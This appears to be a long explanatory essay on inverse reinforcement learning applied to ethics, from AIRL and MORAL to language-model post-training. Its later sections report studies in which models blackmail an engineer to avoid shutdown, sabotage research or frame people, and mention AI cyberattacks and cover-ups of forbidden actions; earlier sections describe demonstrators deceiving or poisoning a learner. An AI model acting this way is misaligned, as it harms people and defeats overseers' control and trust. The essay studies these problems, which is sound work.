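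Two of the restrictions cause problems for ethics. A reward on states alone can't value Ana's act of helping separately from the man's recovery, as the two streets example showed. The requirement that each action have only one possible result rules out most dealings with other people, who may decline an offer or misunderstand it. If Ana offers half her lunch and her colleague might decline, h(s′) depends on the colleague's answer but the probability that Ana makes the offer doesn't, so in general no choice of g and h gives exactly the right score.

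A later variant of AIRL replaces h(s′) with its average over an action's possible results. Kang shows that this removes the mismatch but doesn't guarantee recovery. Suppose one action always leads to a state with a potential of 1, and another leads with equal chance to a state with a potential of 0 or 2. Both actions have an average potential of 1, so the demonstrator's choice between them can't reveal that the potentials differ. Recovery requires an environment varied enough that every difference in potential affects the average after some action. The small random environments Fu and colleagues used were probably varied enough, which may be why AIRL succeeded there even though actions had random results.

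Cao and colleagues show that linked states are not enough. If the demonstrator has only one action available and any state can follow any other, all the states are linked, but the demonstrator's behaviour reveals nothing about what they want because they have no choice. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes environments that meet the original condition but in which AIRL can't recover the reward. It proposes a replacement condition, that only a constant potential can equal its own average one step later in every state. A companion analysis, *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), calls the original condition "overly restrictive" and hard to verify, and defends the same kind of replacement with a proof for discount factors close to 1. The replacement seems too weak on its own, because the checkerboard meets it whenever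 every square can be reached from every other, even though the reward there is ambiguous.

It is also unclear how often the original condition holds. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments meet it, but the *Primer* could not determine whether standard simulated-robot tasks and Atari games do. For a record of human conduct, nobody has a complete list of states to check.

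Observing people who share a reward but act in sufficiently different environments can also help here. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward learned from at least two such experts works in any environment. With a single expert, it guarantees success only for small changes to the environment. Earlier guarantees required the experts' complete policies, but this paper also analyses learning from a limited number of demonstrations.

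### One reward for each expert

If the experts want different things, pooling their recordings would produce a reward that might describe none of them. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, keep them apart. MORAL stands for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning. Markus Peschl had already suggested in 2021 that AIRL could free methods like ethics shaping from features chosen by hand. The later method adds a way to settle disagreements between experts:

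1. Run AIRL separately on each expert's recordings, which gives one learned score per expert. Divide each score by the total that a policy imitating that expert earns, so that the scales are comparable.
2. Start with every set of non-negative weights up to a certain size equally likely. If there is a task with a known reward, such as delivering packages, it gets a weight too.
3. Train a policy on the weighted sum of the scores, using the average of the weights that are still plausible.
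4. From the policy's recent behaviour, pick two courses of action whose comparison would rule out the most weights, whichever way the answer goes. Ask a person which is better.
5. Update the probabilities of the weights with the Bradley-Terry formula, and return to step 3.

Each weight here applies to everything an expert does, whereas in the firefighter simulation it applied to a named value. This approach also replaces λ, the number that set how much the prohibition counted, which the designer of the Pac-Man player had to choose by hand. But an observer can no longer see which of two policies is in control at any moment.

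The first test has a single expert and a task that conflicts with a norm. In the Emergency grid, six lost people are scattered over 36 squares, and the agent has 75 steps. It earns a task reward of 0.1 for each step it spends at a fire extinguisher in the corner. The norm, to escort the people to safety, appears only in 50 demonstrations by a program trained to save as many people as possible. The answers to the agent's questions follow a fixed rule, which is to prefer saving more people and, if the numbers are equal, spending more time at the extinguisher.

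After 25 questions, MORAL's agent had settled on the preferred balance, saving 5.76 of the six people on average and scoring 40.08 on fighting the fire. Ten questions were enough for a reasonable balance, in which it reliably saved everyone but spent less time at the extinguisher. The baseline, which learned a single reward from pairwise preferences alone, received 1,000 answers. It saved nearly as many people, 5.62, but scored only 12.32 on the fire. A few answers can therefore be enough to set the balance when the agent already has rewards for the main considerations. The baseline's lower score doesn't show that it learns badly from preferences, because MORAL also had the demonstrations and the exact reward for using the extinguisher.

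### Conflicting experts in the Delivery grid

The Delivery grid adds a conflict between goals. It has 256 squares, with 12 places to deliver packages, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and eight vases that break if the agent steps on them. The agent has only 50 steps, so it can't do everything. One demonstrator helps people and the other cleans tiles, and both avoid the vases. The task reward counts only deliveries.

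Peschl and colleagues specified a target ratio of delivering, helping and cleaning for the agent, with each number in the ratio from 1 to 3. The simulated preference-giver always chose the course of action closer to that ratio. With 25 questions per run, most of the resulting policies matched the ratio closely. The preferences did not cover vases, but the agent avoided them when the experts' scores had enough weight. It broke more vases as it gave more weight to deliveries.

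The preference-only baseline received 5,000 answers in each of three settings. It came fairly close to the requested ratios but performed worse overall, and in two of the settings it didn't learn to avoid vases. Peschl and colleagues suspect that the comparisons rarely included examples with few broken vases. The test isn't neutral, because they trained the baseline to prefer whatever came closest to MORAL's average results, and so in effect scored it on how well it reproduced MORAL.

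They also tested how much the choice of questions and unreliable answers affect the results. When the program chose its questions at random, asking 50 gave slightly worse results than asking 25, but more answers helped when the questions were well chosen. Making one answer in ten random sharply increased the mismatch with the requested ratio, and further noise did less harm. Even with 30% of answers random, well-chosen questions did slightly better than random questions with perfect answers. Real people's errors would probably do more harm than random noise because they often follow a pattern, like Ana's Fridays.

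Another test used a hostile preference-giver, who always preferred the course of action that broke more vases. The agent combined only the two experts' scores, without the delivery reward, and it still broke fewer and fewer vases as training went on. Both experts avoid vases, and the weights can't be negative, so no combination of the two scores favours breaking them. As Peschl and colleagues say, this protection exists only if every expert's reward leads to safe behaviour. The same restriction on the weights would also stop a well-meaning preference-giver from removing a prejudice that both experts shared.

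### What kind of compromise it is

Peschl and colleagues prove a theorem about the result. Each learned reward implies a probability for every course of action, by the maximum-entropy formula. Given weights that sum to 1, the best policy is the one that minimises

w₁ · KL(policy, expert 1) + w₂ · KL(policy, expert 2) + …

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution over courses of action is from the one implied by that expert's reward. It is zero when they are identical, and it becomes very large if the policy often does something that the expert almost never does.

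This compromise is not the same as following each expert part of the time. Suppose two experts have an afternoon free and three options:

| Option | First expert | Second expert | Equal-weight compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only help people | 79% | 1% | 23.5% |
| Do some of each | 20% | 20% | 53% |
| Only clean | 1% | 79% | 23.5% |

The theorem's compromise policy multiplies the two experts' probabilities for each option, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Tossing a coin to decide which expert to follow would lead to doing some of each only 20% of the time. The compromise does some of each more than half the time, because neither expert avoids it. An option that even one expert almost never takes becomes unlikely, so each expert's strong aversions have a large effect. This seems sensible when the experts are good judges of different wrongs, but less so if one of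 them avoids something out of habit or squeamishness.

The theorem concerns the behaviour implied by the learned rewards, so it describes a compromise between the experts themselves only if AIRL has fitted them well. It also applies less neatly to a task reward written by the designer, such as the one for deliveries, because that reward doesn't represent a third expert's behaviour. In that case, Peschl and colleagues interpret the experts' terms as a penalty for straying from what the experts would do.

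MORAL gives more evidence about copying and combining behaviour than about recovering values. The demonstrators were programs trained on rewards that the researchers had chosen, and the researchers used formulas to answer all the questions. They also used the whole score f, not just g, the part that the recovery theorem covers. Performance fell when they trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards. They took this as a sign that the rewards were still entangled with the policy that AIRL had trained alongside them.

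The method also doesn't decide whose answers should set the weights. Peschl and colleagues assume one person settles every trade-off, and they accept that technical methods can't determine which values a machine ought to have. If the helper and the cleaner also disagreed about the answers, someone would have to choose between them before the first question.

### People who try to make a robot fail

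*Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games* (Duan, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses real people as opponents. A simulated robot arm tries to grasp an object, and a person at a keyboard tries to pull it away by applying a force in one of six directions. The robot's reward is 0 if it fails to grasp the object, 1 if it keeps hold of it, and 1 − α if the person pulls it away, where α is the penalty for losing the object.

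The researchers recruited 25 people, five for each of five objects. They told them to make the robot fail as often as possible, but not that it was learning from them. Each session lasted about ten minutes. For comparison, they trained the robot against a program that learned how to snatch objects, and with no opponent at all. They then tested each trained robot on 50 grasps, following each successful one with a force in a random direction. These are the averages over the five objects:

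| Training | Grasped the object | Still held it after the disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Against a person | 67% | 47% |
| Against a program | 59% | 47% |
| Alone | 47% | 26% |

Robots trained against people did significantly better than robots trained alone. The benefit was largest for a bottle and a stick, which are easy to pick up badly. The robot that trained alone on the bottle was still holding it after only 4% of attempts, compared with 40% for the robots that trained against people. For one of the other objects, training made almost no difference.

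Duan and colleagues expected people to be better opponents than the program, because people can see where a grasp is weak, but they found no significant difference. Almost any push would break some of the grasps, so seeing the weak point was no advantage there. In a separate trial with all five objects, one of the researchers played the opponent for 200 grasps. After this training the robot held on 34% of the time, compared with 22% after training against the program. A single expert is weak evidence, but the result suggests that an opponent's skill may matter more in harder tasks.

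Some participants didn't act as opponents. One noticed that certain pushes were hard for the robot and stopped using them, apparently to help it. A learner designed to assume that people are hostile would have misinterpreted this participant's behaviour, just as a robot designed to learn from a teacher can misinterpret someone who isn't teaching.

The researchers wrote the robot's reward themselves and the robot did not infer what anybody wanted, so this was not inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that applied IRL to its human opponents would have correctly concluded that they wanted it to drop things, which is not a useful value to adopt. The opponents were useful because they exposed weaknesses in how the robot pursued a goal it already had. People could similarly test a machine's ethics by looking for situations in which it breaks a norm it has supposedly learned, but someone would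 still have to judge which of its responses were wrong.

### Guarding against the worst possible reward

Umar Syed and Robert Schapire's 2007 method uses an imaginary opponent. As Ho and Ermon describe it, the opponent can choose any weighted average of a list of features as the reward, and it picks the one that makes the learner look worst compared with the demonstrator. The learner chooses the policy that does best against this opponent. A weighted average of gains is never lower than the smallest gain, so the learner only has to make its smallest single-feature gain over the demonstrator as large as possible.

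Suppose Ana could share her lunch five days a week. She shares with a colleague on two days and a visitor on one, and eats alone on the other two. The features are meals for the colleague and meals for the visitor. A machine that shares every day could give the colleague three meals and the visitor two, one more each than Ana does. This is an improvement of exactly 1 however the two features are weighted. Giving both spare meals to the colleague would be a larger improvement under some weights, but no improvement if only the visitor mattered.

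The guarantee is stronger in one way than Abbeel and Ng's for feature matching. Abbeel and Ng allow weights of either sign, so any departure from Ana's conduct might be for the worse, and the safe policy is to copy her, including the two days alone. Syed and Schapire's learner can do better than the demonstrator under every reward on the list because the designer has already specified that more of each feature is never bad. That is a large assumption in ethics, and in Pac-Man it would have settled the only question the learner faced, whether eating ghosts was good or bad.

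Like feature matching, this method doesn't need to find the true weights, so it suits a designer who wants good conduct but not one who wants to know what Ana values. It also depends on the list of features. If Ana eats alone twice a week because she needs the rest, and no feature represents rest, the machine's supposed improvement removes something she cares about.

### Demonstrators who mislead on purpose

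Syed and Schapire's guarantee is also only that the learner will do at least as well as the demonstrator, which is no protection if the demonstrator is behaving badly on purpose. AIRL has no defence either, since Fu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from an optimal policy for the true reward. The classifier only compares the learner with the recordings, so if the demonstrator was putting on an act, training ends when the learner has copied the act.

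Such a learner is easy to mislead in principle. Someone who wants it to infer a particular reward only has to act as a Boltzmann-rational person with that reward would. A colleague who dislikes sharing could share on 80% of the days when the machine is recording, and the machine would infer the same 1.39 as it did for Ana. More recordings would make it more certain of the wrong answer. They would help little even if the learner allowed for pretence. If it began with a 10% probability that the colleague was pretending, and the pretence was perfect, the probability would still be 10% after a thousand days, because both explanations predict the same record.

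It can help the learner to find out what the colleague does when no machine is recording, or to hear from people who know them. The lunches are also evidence, because a colleague who is pretending still has to give them away. They have a reason to keep pretending only if they expect to gain more from deceiving the machine than the lunches are worth to them. Demonstrations in which the person gives up nothing, such as choices in a game played for a flat fee, don't provide this check.

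A person who controls only part of the data can also do harm. If an honest record shows Ana sharing on 80 of 100 days, adding 25 invented days on which she eats alone lowers the inferred reward for sharing from 1.39 to 0.58. Methods that infer strict prohibitions are even more fragile, because a single staged violation can remove a rule. Keeping each contributor's data separate, as MORAL does, limits how far one dishonest person can distort what the machine learns from the others. The preference-giver could then reduce a dishonest expert's weight, but only if the dishonesty shows in the behaviour they compare. Peschl and colleagues tested a hostile preference-giver with honest experts, but not a hostile expert with an honest preference-giver.

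## Language models and written examples of good conduct

A language model such as Anthropic's Claude first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Its developers then train it to behave as they want, partly on written examples of good responses. People, and increasingly other language models, write these examples and so act as the demonstrators.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, Sun and van der Schaar (2025) treat text generation as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the end to form the next state. For example, a model that has "The color of the sky" might add "is" and then "blue". The developer knows exactly what each action does but has no formula for how good a response is, so only the reward is missing.

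### Copying the examples or learning a reward from them

Fine-tuning on written examples makes each token in them more probable, given the text before it. This is behavioural cloning and, as usual with this method, a small error can lead to a situation the demonstrator never met. For example, if every dangerous request in the examples is followed by a refusal, and the model begins its answer to one with "Sure", it has no example of how to switch to refusing.

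Fine-tuning can also pass on traits that are hard to find in the examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied models fine-tuned on responses from another model, the teacher. They traced the models' tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test largely to the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the tendency, but deleting those prompts from the training data did not. Developers therefore can't rely only on removing bad examples and also have to choose the teacher carefully.

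Inverse reinforcement learning would learn a reward that scores the demonstrator's responses above others, then train the model on the scores of its own responses. Sun and van der Schaar point out that a learner limited to a fixed set of recordings can't find out what happens when it acts differently from the demonstrator. A language model can, because its developer can have it write as many new responses as they like. If the model begins its reply to a harmful request with "Sure" and then refuses, the reward can score that response above one that goes on to comply. But the reward is still learned from the demonstrator's examples, so its scores may be wrong for text unlike them.

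The most familiar method of this kind is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which learns the reward from people's pairwise preferences, usually with the Bradley-Terry model.

Text meets one condition of adversarial IRL's recovery theorem, that each action has one certain result, but fails another, that all states are linked. A text can be reached in one step only from the same text without its last token, so two texts are linked only if they are identical except for their last token. The experiments described next score whole responses, so they don't have to divide the reward between tokens.

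### Recovering the objective of a trained model

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used a trained language model as the demonstrator. They wanted to find out which objective its training had instilled, which could help an auditor who can see a model's responses but not the reward behind them. They used two small research models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M, named after their millions of adjustable parameters. The procedure was:

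1. Train each model by reinforcement learning to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward.
2. Pair non-toxic text from the trained model with toxic text from the original model.
3. Represent each text by numbers that the language model computes internally, and find weights that give the non-toxic text the higher score by a clear margin. Ranking a pair the wrong way round carries an extra penalty.
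4. Train a model on the recovered reward and measure how toxic its text is.

The data included 2,000 online comments from a collection called Jigsaw, half of them toxic. The researchers used 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. The reward recovered from the smaller model classified 84.15% of the test comments correctly, and the one from the larger model 88.52%.

The table shows the probability of toxic text on RealToxicityPrompts, a separate set of prompts.

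| Model | Before training | Trained on the original reward | Trained on the recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.38% | 6.71% | 6.15% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.65% | 22.16% | 22.29% |

Training the smaller model with the recovered reward halved its toxicity and worked about as well as training it with the original reward. Joselowitz and colleagues did not compare this with fine-tuning directly on the same non-toxic text, so the result doesn't show that learning a reward works better than copying.

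The accuracy figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem, because they measure agreement with the labels on the comments, not with the original reward. Both recovered rewards scored slightly higher than the original, so they must differ from it. The pairs were also sorted by toxicity, so a learner could learn to tell toxic from non-toxic text without learning anything specific to the trained model. The larger model's results are consistent with this. Training had hardly reduced its toxicity, yet it produced the more accurate reward, perhaps because a larger model represents text better.

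The method may be more useful for detecting training that went wrong. When the researchers applied it to a poorly trained version of the smaller model, the recovered reward was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. Training on that reward raised the probability of toxic text to 16.51%.

Joselowitz and colleagues also found many different rewards that fit. They kept the reward from each of 60 training passes on the smaller model, and eight of these classified comments about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The researchers consider this variety a strength, because the rewards might reflect different human preferences and a developer could choose between them. That seems doubtful, because all eight rewards came from the same training run on the same data, so their differences depend on when training stopped rather than on what different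 people want.

### Learning from the hardest pairs

Five of the same researchers tried to reduce this ambiguity in *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025). Their method, failure-aware IRL, concentrates on pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The reward has two parts. One learns from every pair, and the other learns only from these failures and has to separate the two members of each pair more decisively. This is sensible because many different rewards can rank the easy pairs correctly.

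Researchers trained four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters to be less toxic, using a public toxicity classifier as the true reward. For each model, they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, one from before training and one from after, and treated the later one as preferred.

Patel and colleagues also compared the recovered scores with the true reward's scores for the same texts. To ignore differences of scale, they subtracted the average from each set of scores and rescaled the set so that its absolute values added up to 1. They then added up the absolute differences between the two sets. This distance is 0 if the rewards agree and 2 if they are opposites. The table gives the results for the maximum-entropy methods on Pythia 410M. Its middle column gives the probability that a randomly chosen preferred text scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one.

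| Method | Preferred text scores higher | Distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels to find failures | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, using only the reward's own scores | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The last method predicted preferences best but was furthest from the true reward. Patel and colleagues write that it came closest, which contradicts their own figures. The method was also 82.5% correct on 10,000 Jigsaw comments, compared with 77.0% for standard IRL.

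This result also conflicts with a conclusion the researchers draw from their theory. They prove that stricter requirements on the failures leave fewer rewards that fit, and conclude that the distance from the true reward can't increase. But ruling out rewards only helps if the true reward, or one close to it, remains. The response from after training may sometimes be the more toxic of the two. The method would then count the true reward's ranking of that pair as a failure and push the learned reward away from the true one. Toxicity labels can help catch such cases, which may be why the version that used them came closer. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that their method may mistake an ambiguous preference for an error.

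As a practical test, they trained another small model, SmolLM2-360M, on the recovered rewards. About 6% of its responses were toxic with the failure-aware reward, 9% with the standard IRL reward and 4% with the true reward.

### Why good predictions are not enough

A reward can predict every preference between pairs of responses and still lead a model to behave badly. Suppose there are three possible replies to an angry customer:

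| Reply | True reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 3 | 5 |
| Curt | 2 | −2 |
| Threatening | −5 | −3 |

Both rewards put the replies in the same order, so the recovered reward ranks every pair correctly. They are 0.8 apart on the scale above, about the same as for the best predictor in the experiment. Suppose the model's attempts at a friendly reply come out as threatening half the time. Under the true reward, trying to be friendly averages −1, so the model should be curt. Under the recovered reward, trying to be friendly averages 1 and being curt gets −2, so a model trained on it would try to be friendly and threaten half its customers. Avoiding this requires knowing how much better one reply is than another, as well as which is better.

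The recovered reward may also depend on the wrong feature. Contemptuous comments often contain swear words, so a reward that penalises swearing will penalise most of the same comments as one that penalises contempt, but it will miss a politely worded insult. Joselowitz and colleagues tested their rewards by adding toxic words to harmless sentences and removing them from toxic ones. The scores changed in the right direction, but a reward that only penalised swearing would have passed this test too.

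Training a model on the reward makes mistakes in it more serious, because training favours whatever scores well. If the reward penalises only swearing, for example, training does nothing to discourage polite contempt. The lower toxicity after retraining shows that the recovered rewards can reduce toxicity on similar prompts. Many different rewards could do that, so the result is weak evidence that the recovered ones are right.

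### Adding reasons to the examples

Unlike a record of actions, a written example can include the demonstrator's explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect Claude. They trained models on different kinds of text and compared the models' behaviour. This is not IRL, because they did not infer a reward function from the examples.

Their main test placed a model in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. Other versions involved sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. The researchers then trained it further on several sets of conversations:

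| Training text | Amount | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | None | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar situations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More text of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

To get more ethical reasoning in the third set, the researchers added instructions for the model that wrote the examples, for instance to be transparent and follow established rules. They removed these instructions before training.

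Training on situations like those in the test reduced misconduct in the test but not in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained partly on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can stop the test from detecting a problem without fixing the problem.

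Training on the advice conversations generalised better. In these conversations, a person rather than the AI faces the dilemma and could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The model trained on this advice had the best overall misconduct score in an older version of the audit, although its training conversations resembled the test much less.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its format. Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without this rewriting, misconduct was 19%, only slightly lower than with no further training. The constitution also states explicitly the ethical judgement that, according to the is–ought objection, demonstrations can't supply.

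In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well, before it learned to hold conversations. Many of the stories described a character's thoughts as well as its actions. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

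### What the reasons may contribute

The results suggest that explanations help a model apply good conduct in new situations. In principle, an explanation can help by distinguishing between values that lead to the same behaviour. If Ana shares her lunch and says, "You haven't eaten," a learner that believes her would expect her to leave food in the fridge anonymously too, but it wouldn't expect this if she had said, "Everyone will see how generous I am."

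But Kutasov and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the reasons. The instructions that produced more ethical reasoning also called for transparency and respect for rules, and rewriting the advice may have changed its recommendations as well as its reasons. The researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work. Anthropic's models also wrote the training text, so those models' traits may have affected the results. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice partly because Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misconduct in the test.

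A more direct experiment would train two models on the same refusals to blackmail an engineer, but with different reasons for refusing. The first model's examples could explain that blackmail would wrong the engineer, and the second's that the engineer would probably report it. Researchers could then test both models in situations where nobody would find out about the blackmail. If the second model blackmailed people more often, that would be good evidence that models learn from the reasons and don't just benefit from longer or more careful examples.

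It is also unclear how far a model acts on the reasons it gives. The explanations in these conversations were addressed to the user, and the researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning. After training on the constitution, models also gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. Still, training on advice improved how the models acted in the test, so they had learned more than how to give good advice.

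Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". According to Lindsey, efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results, because a method can work better than its alternatives and still leave serious failures. Anthropic had used the techniques from *Teaching Claude Why* on every model it released from Claude Opus 4.5 up to May 2026, so Lindsey's assessment probably applies to models trained with them.

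Lindsey's examples of recent misconduct by Claude and other systems include cyberattacks on real people and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. As models improve at this, the reasons they write down may reveal less about why they act as they do.

Training aimed at a measured failure can carry over to other tests, at least when the failure is well defined and AI agents can try many methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark the agents had not trained for, in audits with longer conversations, and in larger models. These tests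 measure conduct, as do those in *Teaching Claude Why*, so neither study shows which values the models acquired.
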